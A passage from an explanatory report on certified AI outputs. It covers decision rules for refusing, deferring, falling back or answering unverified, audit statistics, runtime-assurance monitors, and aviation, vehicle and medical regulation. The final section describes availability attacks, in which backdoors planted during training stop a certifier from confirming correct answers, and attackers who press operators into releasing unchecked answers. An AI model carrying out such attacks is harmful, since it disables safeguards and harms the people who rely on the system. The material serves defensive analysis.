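Producing certificates takes time and money and can make a model less accurate, as the legibility tax shows. If uncertified answers take effect just as easily as certified ones, developers have little reason to produce certificates. Faster computers may not help because, as Jülich points out, they also speed up systems that produce no certificates. Koomullil recommends certificates mainly where an error costs roughly ten times as much as checking, so providers of services where errors cost less would have even less reason to produce them. Neither paper tests how organisations behave, so the prediction that exceptions will spread is based on incentives.

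A distribution shift makes this more likely. Staff who are used to approving the 400 uncertified answers in the opening example may also approve the 800 after the shift, even though these contain six times as many errors. The prover then never gets the retraining it needs, because its failures no longer delay any answers.

One remedy is to pay the system's supplier less for an uncertified answer until a certificate arrives. This rewards better provers but also encourages the supplier to neglect cases that are hard to certify, so the operator would have to monitor accuracy and refusals on those cases too.

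The operator can also record the reason for each exception, as Jülich proposes for undetermined answers. If most exceptions come from time-outs, a faster prover or a longer time limit may help. If most come from questions outside the specification, someone has to extend the specification or accept that the system cannot certify those answers. A limit of, say, 450 exceptions per 1,000 answers would have allowed the original 400 but not the 800 after the shift. Someone would then have had to notice the increase and decide whether to raise the limit.

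## Choosing between refusal, fallback, deferral and an unverified answer

When the retries have run out, an operator can estimate the average loss from each remaining response and choose the lowest. The estimates should cover only cases like the one at hand, in which the checker has accepted no certificate. Let q be the probability that an uncertified answer is wrong, which is one minus the uncertified accuracy. Let h be the probability that a reviewer decides such a case wrongly. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 whoever gives it, a refusal costs 5, and a review takes up time worth 2. The expected losses are then:

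- Answering without a certificate: 100q
- Refusal: 5
- Deferral: 2 + 100h
- Fallback: b + 100f, where b is the cost of the simpler system's poorer performance and f is the probability that it fails

Many tasks have no fallback, so the table compares the other three responses. It uses the uncertified accuracy of the two arithmetic models, 97% and 65%.

| Uncertified accuracy | Reviewer's error rate | Cost of refusal | Answer | Defer | Refuse | Lowest loss |
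|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Answer |
| 65% | 2% | 5 | 35 | 4 | 5 | Defer |
| 65% | 10% | 5 | 35 | 12 | 5 | Refuse |
| 65% | 10% | 60 | 35 | 12 | 60 | Defer |
| 65% | No reviewer | 60 | 35 | – | 60 | Answer |

In the first row, the reviewer is more accurate than the system, but deferral isn't worthwhile. Over 100 cases, review would save 100 by preventing one error but take up time worth 200. In the third row, overload has raised the reviewer's error rate to 10%. That is still far below the system's 35%, but refusal costs less than either deferring or giving an unverified answer. With these costs, deferral is better than refusal only if the reviewer's error rate is below 3%.

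A refusal loss of 60 represents a system with no safe way to stop. If nobody can review the case in time, the system should give an answer that has a 35% chance of being wrong, because the expected loss of 35 is lower than the loss from refusing. This is still a poor outcome, which is why a fallback should be built in advance. If a simpler controller loses 10 in performance and fails 5% of the time, its expected loss is 15, less than half that of answering.

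Using overall accuracy instead of accuracy on uncertified answers can reverse the decision. The second arithmetic model got only 1.4% of all its answers wrong, so the expected loss from answering would appear to be 1.4 instead of 35, and the operator would release its uncertified answers. The reviewer's overall error rate may be misleading too, since cases the prover fails on may also be harder for people.

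An operator who records why certificates are missing can apply the rule to each reason separately. Suppose 100 uncertified answers include 10 wrong ones. Releasing them would cost an average of 10 per case, while sending them to reviewers with a 2% error rate would cost 4, so the operator would send all 100 to review at a total cost of 400. Suppose the records then show that 80 of the certificates are missing because the prover ran out of time, and that only 2 of those 80 answers are wrong. The other 20 answers include 8 wrong ones. Releasing the 80 costs 200 and reviewing the 20 costs 80, for a total of 280. The reviewers also receive 20 cases instead of 100, which makes overload less likely.

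### What an audit can establish

The operator can choose the loss assigned to a refusal and test reviewers on known cases, but after a shift, q is unknown until somebody finds the correct answers to some of the new inputs. Until then, the lower possible values of q contribute most of the expected loss from answering. If q seems equally likely to be 97% or 65%, the expected loss is the average of 3 and 35, which is 19. Deferral or refusal is therefore the better starting point.

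The operator can change this by auditing a random sample of uncertified answers, checking each one with a reliable method. If the true error rate q were 5% or more, the chance that 60 sampled answers would all be correct would be at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Sixty answers without an error therefore support, at 95% confidence, a q below 5%. With the costs above, answering then has a lower expected cost than refusing. For answering to have a lower expected cost than deferring to a reviewer with a 2% error rate, q must be below 4%, which takes 74 answers without an error to show at the same confidence.

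A system can easily fail this test even when its answers should be released. If q is 3%, a sample of 60 has only a 16% chance of containing no errors. An operator who decides in advance to tolerate one error needs a sample of 93. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a true rate of 3% is below 5%, the operator must check roughly 600 answers. If each check costs 2, the audit costs 1,200. Releasing an answer instead of refusing saves 2 on average, so the audit recovers its cost only after another 600 uncertified answers, and the inputs may shift again before then.

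The sample must come from the uncertified answers alone, because certified ones would make the error rate look lower. It must also be selected at random rather than from complaints, since people complain only about errors they notice. The checking has to be more reliable than ordinary review. If auditors overlook half of all errors, finding none in 60 answers supports only the claim that the error rate is below 10%.

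The result holds only while the inputs stay the same. A large fall in the certification rate is a good reason to withdraw the result and start again, but a shift can raise q without changing that rate. Continuous auditing gives some protection. Suppose the operator checks one in 20 uncertified answers after release, and q jumps to 37.5%. Five checks will find at least one error about 90% of the time, but by then the system has released about 100 uncertified answers, of which 37 or 38 are wrong. Some correct answers arrive too late to help much, as when a tax office takes months to dispute a return.

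### Is expected loss the right standard?

Expected loss counts a hundred small losses as equal to one loss a hundred times larger. This is reasonable for hotel bookings but harder to defend when the large loss is a death, because other passengers' punctual journeys do not compensate the one who was killed. An irreversible error also removes the chance to learn from it and do better next time. The probabilities that matter most are also the hardest to measure. An audit would need about three million correct answers in a row to support an error rate below one in a million.

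These arguments lead some designers to a stricter rule forbidding any uncertified action that could cause a catastrophe. But refusal can also be catastrophic. An aircraft may crash if its control system stops issuing commands in a storm, and a patient with a heart attack may die if an assistant declines to answer. When every option, including doing nothing, could kill someone, the strict rule forbids them all and gives no guidance.

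A compromise is to limit the probability of catastrophe first, then compare expected losses only among the options that meet the limit. Suppose carrying on has an ordinary loss of 3 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, while slowing down has an ordinary loss of 6 and a 1 in 100,000 chance. A limit of 1 in 10,000 rules out carrying on. A defender of expected loss can reach the same decision by assigning catastrophe a loss of more than about 3,000, because the lower risk then outweighs the extra ordinary loss. In this example, the two sides differ over whether to choose that number or set the limit directly. In practice, the limit prevents anyone from offsetting a high risk of death with large reductions in other losses.

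Both methods need a credible probability, which a distribution shift takes away. When the probability is unknown, a fallback is more valuable than the simple comparison suggests, because its safety doesn't depend on how often the AI is right, though it may still depend on the road surface or the sensors, as the Simplex examples showed.

The operator can also make the decision earlier. Refusing to take off delays a flight, but refusing to fly the aircraft once it is in the air may cause a crash. A system should therefore have to certify that conditions suit it at the last point where refusing would do little harm, such as before take-off or before a car joins a motorway. This will not prevent every emergency, but fewer will begin because the system foreseeably lacked certificates.

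### Aviation

Aviation regulators require engineers to show that a failure with catastrophic effects on a large airliner is extremely improbable, which by convention means less than one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone could not establish this for a neural network, because it would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Because an aircraft in flight cannot stop safely and may have only seconds to respond, fallback is usually the best choice. Deferring to a pilot is a second option if one is alert and has time.

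The main standard for this approach is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It describes a runtime assurance architecture, much like the Simplex architecture, in which a safety monitor checks an unassured function and a switch can transfer control to a recovery function. ASTM offers this as an alternative to proving in advance that the unassured function is safe. The standard mainly covers drones and allows a human to act as the recovery function. ASTM warns that the architecture will not suit every use. ASTM published the first edition in 2017, and the 2021 edition is still active in late 2026. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

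An aircraft on the ground can stop, but stopping on a runway has drawbacks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing aircraft whose neural network estimates its position from camera images. Separate monitors estimate the same position from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The safety system has three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. In the demonstration, a network trained only on morning images had to steer in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

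Under the decision rule, the slow command carries a small loss and keeps the other options open. A system that can only continue or halt must set its halting threshold low enough to be safe, so it will often halt unnecessarily. Adding the slow command lets it respond early to weak evidence.

A system can also avoid an unnecessary fallback by trying a different AI component first. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, examines two networks for the same taxiing task. One was good overall but slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the centre line. The other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. The monitor switches to the second network when the first fails its requirements, and uses the assured fallback only if neither is adequate. After a shift, this helps only if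 the networks fail under different conditions. The monitor also relies on an earlier analysis of where each network works well, which may not cover the new conditions.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for machine learning. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI, from automation that plays no part in decisions to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. In November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. Technical guidance on the most automated systems is also still a proposal, on which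 EASA took comments until 12 August 2026.

In the September paper, EASA says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A pilot who takes over only when certificates are missing will mostly do so in abnormal conditions. The paper also covers AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. Such a tool may not need official qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on unverified outputs for safety. A proof gate could count as this verification if its specification covers everything that matters, but an operator who then began releasing uncertified answers would no longer have grounds to skip qualification.

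The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that continue to learn in operation, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and guidance, and imposes no requirements. Cofer reported in 2020 that one aim of the ASTM standard was to persuade the FAA to let developers improve a complex function without recertifying the whole drone. After a shift, an operator could then retrain the AI while keeping the approved monitor and recovery function unchanged.

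### Road vehicles

A car can usually stop, but the refusal cost depends heavily on where it does so. Engineers have long called the intended end state a *minimal risk condition*. The new UN rules on automated driving call it a *mitigated risk condition*, which avoids implying that the risk is as low as it could be. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. A vehicle could meet this description in a parking spot or in the middle lane of a motorway, but the refusal cost might be 5 in the parking spot and 60 in the motorway lane.

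The time available determines whether a driver can help. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, some driving features need a person ready to take over. These features must check that the person is ready before transferring control, and must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition if nobody responds. A proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also require a mitigated risk condition whenever there is too little time for a person to take over. This fits the decision rule, since a driver's error rate approaches 100% as the time to react approaches zero.

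The new UN rules on fully autonomous driving consist of two instruments that rest on different treaties, so the legal position is less settled than news reports in June suggested. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced that a UN forum had adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that they would take effect in January 2027.

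UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries would recognise one another's vehicle approvals, was still a draft in a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will bind the participating countries unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, though a country that objects in time can stay out. It is therefore not in force in December 2026, but could be at the end of January 2027.

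The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country has to bring into its own law. A country may adopt all or part of it, or give notice that it cannot, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The UN vote did not by itself change what NHTSA requires of manufacturers. The agency has been working on its own framework, and in the summer it extended a consultation on interim guidance for exempting automated vehicles from existing rules so that companies can deploy them commercially.

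The UN texts rely more on a manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after deployment than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. This makes sense for distribution shift, which a fixed set of tests can easily miss. But monitoring depends on what manufacturers must report. In April 2026, the engineering society SAE commented in *ADS* (2026) that the draft required reports when a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place, which the draft did not define. On that reading, a manufacturer would not have to report a car that reached this condition by stopping across the entrance to a fire station. Officials and companies may still settle such questions, since GlobalAutoRegs records that they held a first workshop on 15 October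 about applying both instruments.

Driverless vehicles that stopped in the wrong place have already obstructed emergency crews in American cities. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers about vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (Carrier Management, 2026). The agency called this "a functional insufficiency". Texas responded to similar incidents with new rules on licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

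A power cut in December 2025 shows how a shift can overload deferral. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the safest choice, and so many asked at once that a backlog delayed some responses. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, adds that some stationary taxis blocked others, so freeing them might have required moving particular cars first.

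The cars were probably right in most of these cases, since their rule for dark junctions was sensible. But they lacked confirmation, and waiting for it did more harm as more cars waited. The expected-loss rule should therefore assign refusal a loss that depends on how many cars refuse at once, because one stopped taxi is a nuisance but fifty on the same streets can delay an ambulance. Vehicles that run the same software tend to become uncertain at the same time, so an operator should estimate this loss for the whole fleet. In a power cut, it may be better to let the cars cross at low speed without confirmation and reserve the remote staff for the hardest junctions.

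Who can take over also varies between companies. After an investigation, US Senator Markey (2026) told NHTSA that policies and qualifications for remote assistants differ widely across the industry. A regulator therefore cannot sensibly assume the same human error rate for every company.

### Medical diagnosis

Most diagnoses have no formal specification, so a diagnostic system could certify few or none of its answers. If it certifies none, the accuracy of its uncertified answers is its overall accuracy, and the decision rule reduces to comparing the system with the available doctors.

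In screening, a clinic usually has days to decide. A refusal that delays a reading does limited harm, and a radiologist can take over, so deferral is normally the best response as long as the clinic has enough radiologists. If a new scanner suddenly causes many more deferrals, the clinic can let the queue grow for a few days, bring in more readers or go back to the old scanner, none of which is possible for a car with 0.9 seconds left. The clinic should still limit the wait, because a delay whose harm is rated 5 this week may do much more harm after two months.

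An emergency leaves less time, and refusing to answer can do as much harm as a wrong answer, so a cautious default can serve as the fallback. If someone with chest pain asks whether they can safely stay at home, and the assistant cannot support a reassuring answer, it can tell them to call an ambulance. Suppose an unnecessary call does 5 units of harm and a missed heart attack does 100. The default is then better whenever the chance that reassurance would be wrong exceeds about 5%. This also depends on how often the assistant uses the default, because if a shift led it to send every caller to hospital, ambulances would reach the real emergencies later.

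US law gives some weight to whether a doctor can check the software's reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on the software. This resembles a requirement for a certificate, with the health professional as the checker. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so a system that reads mammograms is a regulated device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

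Manufacturers can also plan for some shifts. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with a device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. If the plan covers retraining for a new type of scanner, the manufacturer can retrain the model without a new application. This shortens the time the clinic has to rely on extra reviews or refusals.

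The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many AI-based medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state. Stopping safely is easy for software that reads mammograms but harder for a system that adjusts a ventilator, where switching off may be the most dangerous choice. The designer of such a system has to create a safe state for it to enter when someone stops it.

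These requirements are not yet binding on medical devices in late 2026. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date. Until the requirements take effect, the EU's existing rules for medical devices apply. The oversight requirements also let a hospital give a doctor the power to override every answer without measuring how often the doctor would be right to do so, which is the most important number in the decision rule.

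### Forcing a system to refuse

Requiring proof before an answer is used also creates a security problem, because an attacker who can't make the checker accept a wrong answer may still be able to stop the system from certifying right ones. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz and Kwiatkowska, 2021) demonstrates this for image classifiers whose answers are used only if a certifier confirms that small changes to the image would not alter them. By interfering with training, an attacker can greatly reduce how often the certifier succeeds. Most inputs then go to the fallback, which may have been designed for occasional use.

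Soundness does not protect against an attacker who lowers the certification rate, because every certificate the checker accepts is still valid. In the opening example, the rate fell from 60% to 20%. If an attacker caused the same fall without making the answers less accurate, refusals per 1,000 inputs would rise from 400 to 800. The total loss would rise from 2,000 to 4,000 if each refusal carried a loss of 5, and from 24,000 to 48,000 if each carried a loss of 60. Deferral shifts the harm to the reviewers, who become slower and less accurate on everyone else's cases as well.

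The attacker may also be counting on the pressure of hundreds of blocked answers to make the operator temporarily release uncertified ones. The attacker can then submit the wrong answer that the gate would have stopped. An audit from before the attack gives no assurance about such answers, because the attacker chose them to be harmful. The operator should therefore decide before any attack which actions may never take effect without a certificate.

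Some organizations can gain from refusals without attacking the system. Suppose an insurer pays claims automatically only when its system can certify them. Whenever the prover fails, the insurer saves money, at least for a while. If the insurer also runs the prover, it has little reason to improve the prover. A regulator could require the insurer to pay by a fixed date unless a person has examined the claim and given reasons for rejecting it. The insurer would then bear some of the cost when its system fails to certify a claim.

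Ordinary precautions reduce the damage from both attacks and accidents. An operator can limit how much of the prover's time and the reviewers' attention any one user takes up, so that a flood of requests from one source does not delay everyone else. Recording certification rates by source helps show whether a drop affects everyone or comes from a few accounts. The fallback and the review team also need enough capacity for a period with no certificates at all, or the operator needs a plan for closing the least important services first. For example, a driverless taxi operator could send cars to parking spots a few at a time while remote staff can still keep up, instead of letting them all stop where they are.
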